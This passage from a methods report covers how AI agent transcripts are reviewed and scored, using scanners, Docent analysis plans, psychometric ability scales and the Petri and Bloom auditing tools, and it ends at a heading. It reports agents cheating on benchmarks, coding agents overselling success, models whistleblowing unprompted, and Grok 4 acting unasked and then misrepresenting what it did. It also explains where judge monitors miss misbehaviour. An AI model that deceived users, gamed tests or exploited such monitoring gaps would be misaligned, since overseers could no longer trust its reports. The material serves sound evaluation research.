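| Total | 1,000 | 75 | 21 | 59 |

The reviewer read half of the transcripts that the scanner had flagged and one in 19 of the others. She found 20 broken promises in the flagged transcripts and one in the others. Scaling up for the transcripts she didn't read gives about 40 flagged and 19 missed, so the scanner's estimated recall is 40 out of 59, or 68%. Without this adjustment, it would be 20 out of 21, or 95%.

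Even that figure is rough, because the 95% interval for 1 case in 50 runs from 0.4% to 10.5%, so the scanner may have missed anywhere from 3 to 100 broken promises. Taking the 40 flagged cases as given, recall could be anywhere from 29% to 93%. To narrow that range, the reviewer would have to read many more unflagged transcripts, most of which would contain nothing of interest. CAISI had people check every successful case of cheating that its tool detected, but it still warns that the tool may have missed others.

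When a behaviour is very rare, a broad scanner can help. For example, testers who suspect that an agent looked up the answers online can flag every transcript in which it used the internet, then read those to decide which involved cheating. This reduces the reading without relying on a judge model to recognise cheating, but it misses cheating that did not use the internet.

Dubois and colleagues also suggest giving a scanner an "other" category, with an explanation for each case the judge model puts there. Without this category, the judge model has to put unfamiliar behaviour into an existing one, and the reviewer sees only a normal-looking count. The Cybench scanner had no "other" category. Cases where an agent declared a challenge unsolvable would have been natural candidates for it, and the researchers might have noticed the gap before they labelled 400 samples. Reviewers still need to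 read cases in the ordinary categories, because a judge model can confidently choose the wrong one.

### References to messages in Inspect Scout

The researchers ran these scanners in Inspect Scout, an open-source program that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs. The program runs a scanner once on each transcript and displays the results in a viewer. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners of both kinds, code checks and judge models.

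Each result from a judge model can include an answer, an explanation and references to messages. In an example from Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, a user asks for help breaking into somebody's wifi. The judge model answers "yes" when asked whether the assistant refused, and its explanation cites message 2 as [M2]. The program stores that message's identifier with the result, so a reviewer can go straight to the passage.

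This helps a reviewer quickly detect a false claim when the passage does not contain what the judge model reported. It is less useful when the passage does contain it but omits relevant context. For example, the judge model may correctly cite a refusal at message 3 even though the agent complied at message 7, and a reviewer who reads only message 3 will confirm the wrong category. She has to read further to catch this kind of error, which is one reason to look at several turns around a reference.

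Reviewers can also record their own verdicts in the viewer, or list transcripts and expected answers in a spreadsheet. Whenever the scanner runs, Inspect Scout compares its answers with theirs. People other than the program's makers also use it. METR's *Running Scans* explains how to run Inspect Scout's scanners over METR's evaluation results, and CAISI says in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that its staff helped shape some of the features.

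### Open questions in Docent

Inspect Scout is most convenient when testers already have a question to ask of every transcript. Docent is designed for less settled questions, such as why one model does worse than another. Transluce's *Search and Clustering* describes a version of Docent in which a user selects the failed runs, searches them for problems with the environment, and has the software cluster the results into groups of similar cases.

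Since June 2026, users have mainly worked through what Transluce, in *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), calls an analysis plan. The user puts a question to a coding agent such as Claude Code, which writes a short program. Docent displays the program as a series of steps that a person can inspect. A query step selects, filters or counts records in a database. A reading step has a language model read the selected material and answer a question about it. An example in Transluce's *Analysis Plans* works like this:

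1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A small language model reads each transcript separately and describes any mistakes in one or two sentences.
3. Another query collects the 100 descriptions.
4. A larger model reads all the descriptions together and sorts them into five to ten groups.

The reviewer can open each step and see the query or prompt, the input and the results. The tool shows these steps because coding agents make mistakes that are not visible in a finished report. Transluce's examples are misreading data, making unjustified assumptions and picking examples that support a misleading story. In a demonstration, Transluce's staff searched for cheating on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent software repairs. The first query selected 200 runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. A reviewer who sees that query knows that any rate of cheating applies only to successful runs,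 which would not be clear from a sentence such as "10% of runs showed cheating".

| | Inspect Scout | Docent |
|---|---|---|
| Typical starting point | One question for every transcript | An open question about a collection |
| Who usually writes the analysis | The researcher | A coding agent, at the user's request |
| Typical result | An answer, explanation and references for each transcript | Answers for each transcript, then groups of similar cases |
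| Human labels | A validation set that the program compares with the scanner's answers | Labels attached to runs, which can help to measure a judge model |

The two overlap, since Docent can also apply one rubric to every transcript. But grouping adds the risk of losing a mistake between steps. In the four-step example, the larger model never sees the transcripts, so if the small model leaves a mistake out of its description, no group can contain it. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, each step can cite only the material it received directly, so the references for a claim about a group point to the short descriptions, and the reviewer has to go back another step to reach the agent's own words.

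Transluce warns that a language model asked to compare two transcripts will probably report a difference even if there isn't one. It advises users to have the model measure something in each transcript separately, such as the time an agent spent exploring files, and then look at the resulting chart themselves. Direct comparisons are still useful for suggesting hypotheses. Docent doesn't show the reading model details such as scores unless the user includes them. This is a sensible precaution, because Tapwal and colleagues found that labels can sway the reasons a judge model gives.

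The amount of checking depends on the user. Depending on the account's settings, Docent either holds the reading steps until someone approves them or approves them automatically. If nobody opens the steps, the report is no more reliable than one from a coding agent working alone.

Older descriptions of Docent give more weight to its rubric refinement feature. A user describes a behaviour loosely, for example as "cheating", and a language model reads some transcripts, drafts a detailed rubric and asks about borderline cases. The user can also mark verdicts she disagrees with and have the model revise the rubric. This fits Shankar and colleagues' finding that people work out their criteria while grading. But Transluce's *Rubric Refinement* page no longer recommends the feature as a main way of working and remains only for people who already have rubrics. Users now review the prompts in an analysis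 plan instead.

When Transluce introduced Docent in 2025, users could also change a run at an earlier point and resume it from there. This tests a suspected cause more strongly than reading the transcript does. If an agent failed after misreading an error message, a tester could correct the message, resume the run and see whether the agent succeeded. The feature may no longer be available, since the index of Transluce's May 2026 documentation, *Docent*, lists no page about it. Testers can still fix a suspected fault and run the whole task again. After Transluce added missing software packages, for example, GPT-4o's success rate on the security benchmark InterCode rose from 68.6% to 78%.

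### Screens made for one kind of output

Some practitioners prefer to build their own review screens. *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (AI Evals FAQ, 2025) recommends this because a general viewer shows every transcript in the same form, whatever the task. A custom screen should display emails as emails and colour code as a programmer's editor does. The reviewer should be able to see the whole transcript, with less important details hidden until she wants them.

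For the kettle shop, such a screen might show the customer's message and the assistant's reply next to the policy page the assistant opened. The reviewer could see at a glance that it was the page on unwanted goods. In a general viewer, she might have to scroll past a long search log to find that out.

Other suggestions are meant to keep people reading. A counter such as "Trace 45 of 100" shows reviewers how much is left, and keyboard shortcuts speed up labelling and moving to the next case. Buttons let reviewers report a bug or add a case to a test set without leaving the screen. The FAQ also recommends keeping the screen simple, and its author rarely uses all of these features in one program. Its advice is based on experience, and it includes no measurements of whether the features improve labels.

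The FAQ also recommends starting with the cases an automated check has flagged and showing the check's verdict on each. This helps reviewers find faults quickly, but it is a poor way to measure how common they are, because the share of bad replies will be much higher near the front of the queue than in the whole collection. It also conflicts with the advice from Dubois and colleagues to hide automated verdicts from labellers. A team can avoid both problems by keeping one queue of flagged cases with verdicts, for repairing the assistant, and another of randomly sampled cases without verdicts, for estimating how often the assistant fails and how well the checks work.

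### The cost of reading and the pull of vivid cases

Even with a good screen, reading transcripts is slow. If a token is about three quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, a transcript of 200,000 tokens takes ten hours. At that length, the 400 Cybench runs would take 4,000 hours, or about two working years. The actual time is lower because much of a transcript is tool output that a reviewer can skim, but a person will still read only a small share.

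The main weakness of the view that tools should only direct attention is that directing attention also strongly affects the result. If a tool picks 50 transcripts out of 1,000, most of the other 950 will go unread. This influence is easier to check than an automated score's, because a reviewer can sample the unread transcripts. But testers have to set aside time for that, and reading 50 of them and finding nothing can feel like wasted effort even when it is useful evidence.

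People reading transcripts are also tempted to generalise from what they remember best. Transluce describes a run in which GPT-4o, after failing a task repeatedly, produced nonsense about "chestnut facts". This memorable run does not show how often GPT-4o breaks down in this way. Counting how often something happens can explain more. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* recounts that GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and that Transluce traced the gap to time-outs.

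Some serious behaviours are also too rare to measure by casual reading. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling, a way of creating a false appearance of success, in 1.8% of sessions with coding agents. A reviewer who reads 40 random sessions has a 48% chance of seeing no cases (0.982⁴⁰). She would need to read about 165 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If she finds one in her first ten, she may conclude that the problem is several times as common as it is.

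Comparing rates can also mislead if the transcripts differ. In the same study, each model had worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, and one model's users may have given it harder tasks, so the results do not support a ranking of the models.

Dubois and colleagues advise testers to draw conclusions from figures for the whole collection and to use examples only for illustration. They also recommend a baseline. If agents mention being tested in 5% of evaluation runs, that figure means little until someone counts how often they do so in ordinary use. The kettle shop's joke may be the only one in a thousand replies, so the staff should look for others before they rewrite the assistant's instructions.

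## Scales of ability and task difficulty

The share of replies that contain jokes also depends on which customers wrote to the shop that month. Any such rate describes a model and a set of cases together, so if the shop adds harder questions to its test battery, the assistant's score falls even though the assistant hasn't changed. Researchers who borrow from psychometrics want scores that describe the model itself. They hold that people can't interpret a score such as 84% on "reasoning" by itself. People also need a stated meaning for the scale and evidence connecting the score to the ability it is named after.

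### Construct validity

*Measurement* in this sense starts from what social scientists call a construct, a quantity such as reasoning ability that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper on psychological tests by Cronbach and Meehl and describes two kinds of evidence for it. The first is convergent validity, which means that scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together. The second is discriminant validity, which means that those scores should be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities.

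A single score on GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school math word problems, can mix two abilities. Its creators attribute the difficulty of the problems to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Suppose two models each solve 80 of 100 problems. The first misreads 20 long problems but reasons correctly from its misreading. The second understands every problem but makes reasoning errors in 20 that need many steps. Simpler wording would raise only the first model's score.

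Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, suggest rating how much of each skill every GSM8K problem requires. They consider the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, but think scores have probably risen partly because models saw the questions in training. They also think an analysis of models' errors would have made the benchmark more useful, and they ask for greater clarity when people treat its scores as a measure of general logical reasoning.

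### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues used GSM8K as the worked example in a review that started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened the titles and abstracts against three criteria, including whether the paper tested the abilities of language models, and left 522. Its F1 score against human labels was 84% in a check on 50 papers. 29 expert reviewers then read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

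One reviewer answered a list of questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made from the results. A second reviewer converted the answers into fixed categories, and the first checked them.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Measures something with several component abilities | 61.2% |
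| Uses exact matching for at least some scores | 81.3% |
| Uses a judge model for at least some scores | 17.1% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the benchmarks with a definition, 47.8% defined a contested concept, such as "harmlessness". Another common problem, found in 12.3% of cases, was that the creators took all their questions from datasets that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

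The review has its own measurement problem. Two reviewers separately coded 46 of the papers, with an average kappa of 0.524. Bean and colleagues used a version of kappa that assumes guessing reviewers would choose each option equally often, so for a question with two options, a kappa of 0.524 means the reviewers agreed on 76% of papers. It is fairly easy to tell whether a paper reports a statistical test, but two experts could easily disagree about whether a definition is contested. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

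### Item response theory

Psychometricians have a standard method for separating a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions, called item response theory. An item is a single question or task. In the two-parameter version, the probability P that a model passes an item is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success, P, is always 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply P changes around that point. With a = 1 and θ = 1, the model has a 73% chance of passing an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of passing one of difficulty 2. With a = 3, those chances are 95% and 5%.

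Software estimates abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of which models passed which items. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Testers often set zero at the average ability of the models in the table. A model with an ability of 1 is then one unit above that average, and its score changes when testers add stronger models, unless they hold the difficulty of some items fixed.

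A fitted difficulty also does not explain what makes an item hard, because the calculation uses only passes and failures, not the item's text. Suppose the kettle shop tests ten assistants and three questions come out with a difficulty of 2. The first requires the assistant to recognise that "won't switch on" describes a fault. The second requires it to count days across two months, and the third has a mistake in its answer key. The shop would have to respond to each differently, but it can't tell how from the difficulty alone. A new question has no fitted difficulty until several assistants have attempted it.

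Statisticians can look for underlying abilities in a table of test scores, but what they find depends on which models and tests are in the table. One analysis of language models found three abilities, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while another found a single general ability.

### Describing demands in advance

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts by describing the task instead. It introduces 18 scales of what a task demands, each with a rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and gives three example tasks per level. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two, atypicality and volume, measure how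 unusual a task is and how long a competent person would need for it. Unguessability, a separate measure, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

CheckList's grid also sorts tests by capability, but it has no levels. With levels, a tester can describe a task more precisely. In one classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

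For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. As a rule of thumb for all the scales, about one person in 10 should be able to solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. The meaning of a level therefore does not depend on the models being tested. But Zhou and colleagues did not check these proportions by giving the items to people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to fill this gap with items that people have already attempted, although it uses a language model to help convert their results into success rates for the world's population.

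Zhou and colleagues go further and call these ratio scales, like length, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. They say that doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). This does not fit their own curves. Log-odds are positive whenever success is more likely than failure, and halving a positive number leaves it positive, so a model that starts above a 50% chance of success would never fall below it. A reviewer should therefore read the levels as ordered steps.

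### Drawing an ability profile

GPT-4o rated every item on each of the 18 scales. For each rating, it received the item and the scale's rubric, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. The battery has 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks, so this produced 289,944 ratings.

To measure one ability, such as knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items at each level on which no other demand is rated higher, so a model is less likely to fail for some other reason. They calculate the share of these items that the model passes at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Repeating this for all 18 scales gives the model's ability profile.

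Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, estimated from 3,785 items, of which it passed 62%. If testers added hundreds of copies of the hardest items, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because it would pass the same share of items at each difficulty level. The estimate uses only Llama's results, so adding other models cannot change it.

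The estimates are less reliable at the top of the scale. The battery has few good items above level 5, and the best models still pass many of those at level 5. To complete the curve, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume every model fails, and give it half of the total weight. An ability estimate above 5 therefore depends partly on that assumption.

The same ratings can show what a benchmark measures. One set of civil service exam questions was supposed to test logical reasoning, but the ratings show that they also make considerable demands on most of the other abilities. As with GSM8K, a low score could reflect a weakness in any of them.

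### Predicting success on new tasks

If the ratings describe what makes tasks hard, they should help predict which tasks a model will pass. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, which newer models have since overtaken. For each model, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict success from the 18 ratings and unguessability. They compared the forests with a small Llama model trained to predict success from the question's text and with an older method that uses word embeddings.

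They measured the predictions with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones:

| Predictor | New items from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
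| Trained Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings predicted no better than the trained Llama model on known tasks, but they did better on unfamiliar ones. The predicted chances of success were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of 1.1 percentage points on known tasks and 3.7 on new benchmarks. The results were weaker for some of the strongest models. On new benchmarks, AUROC was 0.826 for GPT-4o but 0.710 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute o1's lower score partly to a shortage of items hard enough for it. Models have improved a lot since then, so the shortage is probably worse now.

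*Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. In the supplement to that version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tested how much each kind of rating contributes. With only atypicality, volume and unguessability, AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.644. With everything except those three, it was 0.731, so most of the predictive power comes from the ability and knowledge ratings. They also tried simpler ratings, including GPT-4o's rating of a question's difficulty from 1 to 5. None of these, alone or combined, gave an AUROC above 0.765 on known tasks.

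People cannot easily follow a random forest, so the supplement also offers a formula that anyone can calculate. For each scale, it takes the item response curve with a = 1 and puts the model's ability in place of θ and the rated demand in place of b. It then combines the resulting chances, along with a term for guessing. The best version of the formula is:

prediction = (average of each chance^0.25)⁴

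The formula gives low chances somewhat more influence than an ordinary average would. Zhou and colleagues illustrate their method with a model whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task whose demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability is two levels too low. The chances for the four abilities are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%, and without the guessing term the formula gives a 57% chance of success. The three adequate abilities largely offset the inadequate one, and with 18 scales a single shortfall would count for even less. In the supplement's tests, this formula reached an AUROC of 0.757, but its predicted chances were off by an average of 10.6 points. The random forest predicts better, but a reviewer can't use it to work out why an item got its prediction.

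### Checking a profile from single items

A reviewer can check a single rating much as she would check a label in AnalyticScore. She reads the item, compares it with the rubric and its examples, and enters a different level if she disagrees. But one correction among thousands of items will barely change a measured ability. It can also unexpectedly affect the curve for another ability. If an item is rated 4 for natural science and 4 for logic, raising the logic rating to 5 removes the item from the natural science curve, because another demand now exceeds level 4. She therefore has to consider all 18 ratings to check that an item belongs on a curve.

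She also cannot confirm or refute an ability from one result. If the slope were 1, a model with an ability of 4.3 would fail 21% of items at level 3. She can check the ability better by sampling items from each level, correcting their ratings and seeing whether the pass rates still fall as the level rises. She should then read some of the failures, because a model may fail a science question through an arithmetic error that the ratings did not account for.

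When Zhou and colleagues looked only at items where a given demand was at least as high as all the others, higher ratings went with more failures on 17 of the 18 scales. The exception was spatial reasoning. They point out that few of their items require much of it, which may explain the result. Even so, a reviewer has little reason to trust a model's spatial score until someone adds better items.

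Checking all 289,944 ratings by hand is impractical. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so one person would need about 2,900 to 5,800 hours, or roughly one and a half to three working years.

### When a model assigns the ratings

Because GPT-4o did this work, its errors become part of the scale, as with any judge model. Zhou and colleagues had five of the study's co-authors rate a sample of 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each item. The raters discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and otherwise took the majority rating. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on the r_WG index, compared with 0.83 among the human raters before discussion.

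These figures allow for more disagreement than they seem to. The index, r_WG, is 1 minus the ratio of the variance between raters to the variance expected from random ratings, which is 2.92 on a six-level scale. Two raters who were one level apart on every item would have a variance of 0.5 and an r_WG of 0.83. An error of one level matters a great deal if each level is supposed to be ten times rarer in the population than the one before. In one passage, the preprint describes the same range and average as a Spearman correlation, which would measure something different.

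Good predictions are evidence that the ratings contain useful information about difficulty, but they do not establish that level 4 means undergraduate knowledge. If GPT-4o rated every item one level too low, every ability would fall by about one level, but the random forest would predict exactly as well as before, since it only needs consistent ratings. When the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B assigned the ratings, its agreement with people on formal science, which includes mathematics and logic, was only 0.54, but AUROC on known tasks was still 0.803.

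Errors that affect some items more than others are worse, because they can change the shape of a profile. *KLEAR* (2026), which uses a model to rate Korean benchmark questions on two shorter scales, found one such error. The model agreed with two human annotators (kappa 0.69) better than they agreed with each other (0.60) on how much a question requires people to apply knowledge to a case. But when rating how much knowledge a question requires, it tended to choose "school level" where the annotators chose "specialised professional". A similar error in Zhou and colleagues' battery would place specialist questions among the easier ones and make models look less knowledgeable than they are. Models also fell short of experts on a task about how readers select evidence from a passage in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025).

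The supplement gives some evidence that GPT-4o does not rate items by how hard it finds them itself, which a reviewer might also suspect because the ratings predicted GPT-4o's successes better than any other model's. GPT-4o was still the most predictable model when DeepSeek-V3 or Llama-3.1-8B assigned the ratings, and DeepSeek-V3's ratings predicted success on new benchmarks with an AUROC of 0.739, almost as well as GPT-4o's. Having a second model rate the items takes little effort, and people can then look at the items on which the two disagree. Like voting among models, this check misses errors that both models share, so people should also rate a random sample.

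Other researchers have started to use the scales, though this does not in itself repeat the prediction tests. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them, again with ratings from GPT-4o, to choose smaller test sets. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares models' abilities with the demands of jobs. It warns that its profiles describe models on their own, whereas companies often deploy them with memory, planning programs and other tools that make up for their weaknesses. Tools can also introduce weaknesses, as when the kettle shop's assistant searched the policy pages and opened the wrong one.

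## Automated audits that send selected cases to people

Finding a weakness like that requires putting the assistant in a situation where it shows, and the kettle shop can't write out every such situation. Some researchers therefore want one language model to invent situations for another and a judge model to score the transcripts, so people mainly read the cases that look worst.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced an open-source tool of the same name, argues that a team that can test only a few behaviours will probably miss much of what matters. In its announcement of the tool, Anthropic wrote that the volume and complexity of possible behaviours "far exceeds what researchers can manually test". UK AISI likewise describes vast amounts of output that are hard to make sense of. Anthropic also defended rough scores in the announcement, arguing that it is hard to make progress on problems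 nobody can measure and that even coarse figures help researchers decide where to look.

### From a seed instruction to a ranked list

In Petri, an auditor model runs a conversation with the target, which is the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. A person starts by writing a seed instruction, a short plain-language text that describes a scenario and often names the behaviour to look for. In one of Anthropic's examples, the auditor has to play a hospital patient who believes a doctor is poisoning them through a drip, and it must avoid saying anything clearly implausible. The kettle shop might write: "Play a customer who dropped her kettle and wants the refund meant for faulty ones. Stay friendly, and mention that another employee already agreed. See whether the assistant promises money it has no authority to pay."

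The auditor then writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. It also plays the user, invents tools such as an email program, and makes up their results. If the target refuses, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. Early versions of the auditor often gave up after one refusal or pressed the target until it gave in, so Anthropic read the transcripts and revised the auditor's instructions.

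The judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deception of the user, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise). The 2025 version had 36 dimensions. The judge model has to pick out quotations before it writes its summary and its reasons for the scores. Anthropic reports that the judge invents fewer details this way, based on an impression rather than a published measurement. Tapwal and colleagues chose a similar order for their judge model.

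People then sort the transcripts by score and read the most interesting ones. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, part of the tool's current documentation, describes what the log contains.

| Decision | Who makes it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario to test | A person | The seed instruction |
| Dimensions to score | A person, who may accept the defaults | A score on each dimension |
| System prompt, user's messages, tools and their results | Auditor model | Every message and tool call, with the auditor's reasoning |
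| When to roll back | Auditor model | Every branch, including abandoned ones |
| Scores | Judge model | A reason for each score above 1, with references to messages |
| Which transcripts to read | A person, usually guided by the scores | Only what the person writes down |
| Whether a flagged case is a real problem | A person | Only what the person writes down |

A reviewer can retrace the automated steps closely. She can rescore an old log with a different judge model, without rerunning the audit, to check whether a verdict depends on the choice of judge. The human decisions at the end are harder to retrace. A team that reports "We found no serious deception" may have read 200 transcripts or five, so it should record which ones it opened.

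### The pilot of October 2025

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 target models with 111 seed instructions. Five models (two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google) each served as auditor, producing 555 transcripts per target, or 7,770 in all. The same five models each scored every transcript as judges. Anthropic says such transcripts are often tens of thousands of tokens long. If each were 20,000 tokens long, one person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly four working years to read them all.

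Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best on most dimensions. In Anthropic's chart, both averaged about 0.15 on the broadest dimension, "misaligned behavior", which is scored from 0 to 1, while the worst model averaged about 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for deceiving users, about 0.07. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

The averages mean little in absolute terms, because many of the seeds are not meant to bring out the behaviour being scored. If only ten of the 111 seeds gave a model any reason to lie, a model with the worst possible score on those ten and a perfect score on the rest would average 0.09. A model that averages 0.07 could therefore still lie often when it has a reason to. Anthropic recommends comparing models with one another instead.

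A closer study of whistleblowing shows how transcripts can add to the scores. Some targets, acting as agents in fictional companies, had tried to report wrongdoing without being asked. After reading such transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's researchers suspected four influences and removed them one at a time. Models reported less often when they had less autonomy, when the company's leaders were not involved, and when there was no wrongdoing. The fourth influence, dramatic remarks such as "The FDA cannot find out about this", had a measurable effect on only two models.

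Some models tried to report a company for releasing clean water into the ocean, even though the documents said this was harmless. Anthropic concludes from cases like this that the models were partly following the pattern of a familiar story. Someone who saw only a table of reporting rates might think the models were weighing the harm.

Anthropic also warns that the judge is inconsistent in borderline cases, may miss subtle misbehaviour and sometimes flags harmless behaviour. When Anthropic had one judge score the same transcripts twice, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85, where 1 means the transcripts were ranked in the same order both times.

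The judges also differed. One, o4-mini, gave mostly 1s and 10s and was too lenient with worrying transcripts, while GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models more mildly than the other judges. These comparisons include no human labels, so they can't show which judge was right. Anthropic calls Petri "not a substitute for careful human review" and recommends that users read a representative sample of transcripts to learn how far they can trust the judge.

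### Version 2.0 and the move to Meridian Labs

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181, and measures to make the scenarios more realistic. It also repeated the audit on newer models, of which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users. The transcripts are more useful to a developer than that score because they show a recurring pattern in which Grok 4 did something nobody had asked for and then misrepresented it when questioned.

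In May 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of Petri and handed development to Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that also works on Inspect Scout. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the transfer on 8 May. Anthropic wanted people across the industry to see the results as neutral, which is hard when one of the companies being ranked runs the test. Version 3.0 separates the auditor from the target, so users can change one without changing the other. Anthropic says the UK AI Security Institute has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

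According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool now has more than 170 seed instructions and 38 dimensions, and the institute's red team, which looks for weaknesses in models, helps develop it. The transfer removes one conflict of interest, but it cannot stop a judge model from favouring its own family. The documentation's commands use Claude models as both auditor and judge. A team comparing developers would do better to use judges from several companies, as the pilot did.

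### Counting one behaviour with Bloom

Petri searches for problems, while *Bloom*, a related tool from Anthropic, estimates how common a known problem is (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A person describes one behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, and can add example transcripts. One model analyses the behaviour and invents scenarios that might bring it out. Another plays the user and supplies any tool results. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour.

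The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. If the kettle shop ran 100 scenarios about unauthorized refunds and 12 scored at least 7, the rate would be 12%. Bloom normally generates new scenarios on every run, so Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish their settings along with the rate. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, users of the current version can edit the generated scenarios before the audit begins.

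Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judge models with human labels on 40 transcripts, covering 12 behaviours. The Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's announcement of Bloom gives lower figures for other judges, including 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for the best judge runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The Claude models had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes.

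A high Spearman correlation is good evidence that a judge can put transcripts in a sensible reading order, but weaker evidence that it can count how many reach a given score. If a judge scored every transcript two points lower than people did, the correlation would still be 1, but the transcripts that people scored 7 or 8 would no longer count towards the elicitation rate. Gupta and colleagues therefore also grouped the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently in the low and high groups. In the few cases where one gave a low score and the other a high one, the researchers found no systematic error. Some of those transcripts were full of technical jargon, and others showed borderline behaviour.

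They also tested whether Bloom could tell ordinary Claude models from versions instructed to show a quirk, such as flattery. The judge could not see those instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of ten quirks, but not for self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

### Cases below the top of the list

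Reviewers will probably not read a bad case that the judge model scores low, which is a risk with any tool that selects transcripts for people. The log won't make the mistake stand out either, because the judge must explain only scores above 1.

Some of the ranking is also due to chance. Suppose scores followed a bell curve and two rounds of scoring by the same judge had a correlation of 0.8, about the middle of the range Anthropic found. Only about half of the transcripts in the top 5% in the first round would be there again in the second. Real scores are whole numbers with many ties, so the exact share will differ, but a reviewer who reads only the top 5% will miss some cases by chance.

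Anthropic considers some of this variation useful for exploration because it makes a judge less likely to underrate the same group of transcripts every time. This helps only if a team scores the transcripts more than once or uses several judges, and it doesn't help with a kind of misbehaviour that every judge misses. A judge can record unfamiliar problems under Petri's broad dimensions, such as "needs attention", but only if it detects them.

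A transcript may also have no score because the judge model refused to score it. According to Meridian Labs' list of changes, the current version keeps these transcripts and records the refusal. Models tend to refuse harmful material, so these transcripts may be among the worst, and a reviewer should look for them separately.

As with scanners, the best remedy is to read a random sample of low-scoring transcripts too. Petri makes this faster by listing notable moments from each transcript, with references to the messages. But the same judge model selects those moments, so the list may omit whatever it missed when scoring. Reviewers therefore need to read at least some of the sampled transcripts in full.

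### Scenarios that look staged

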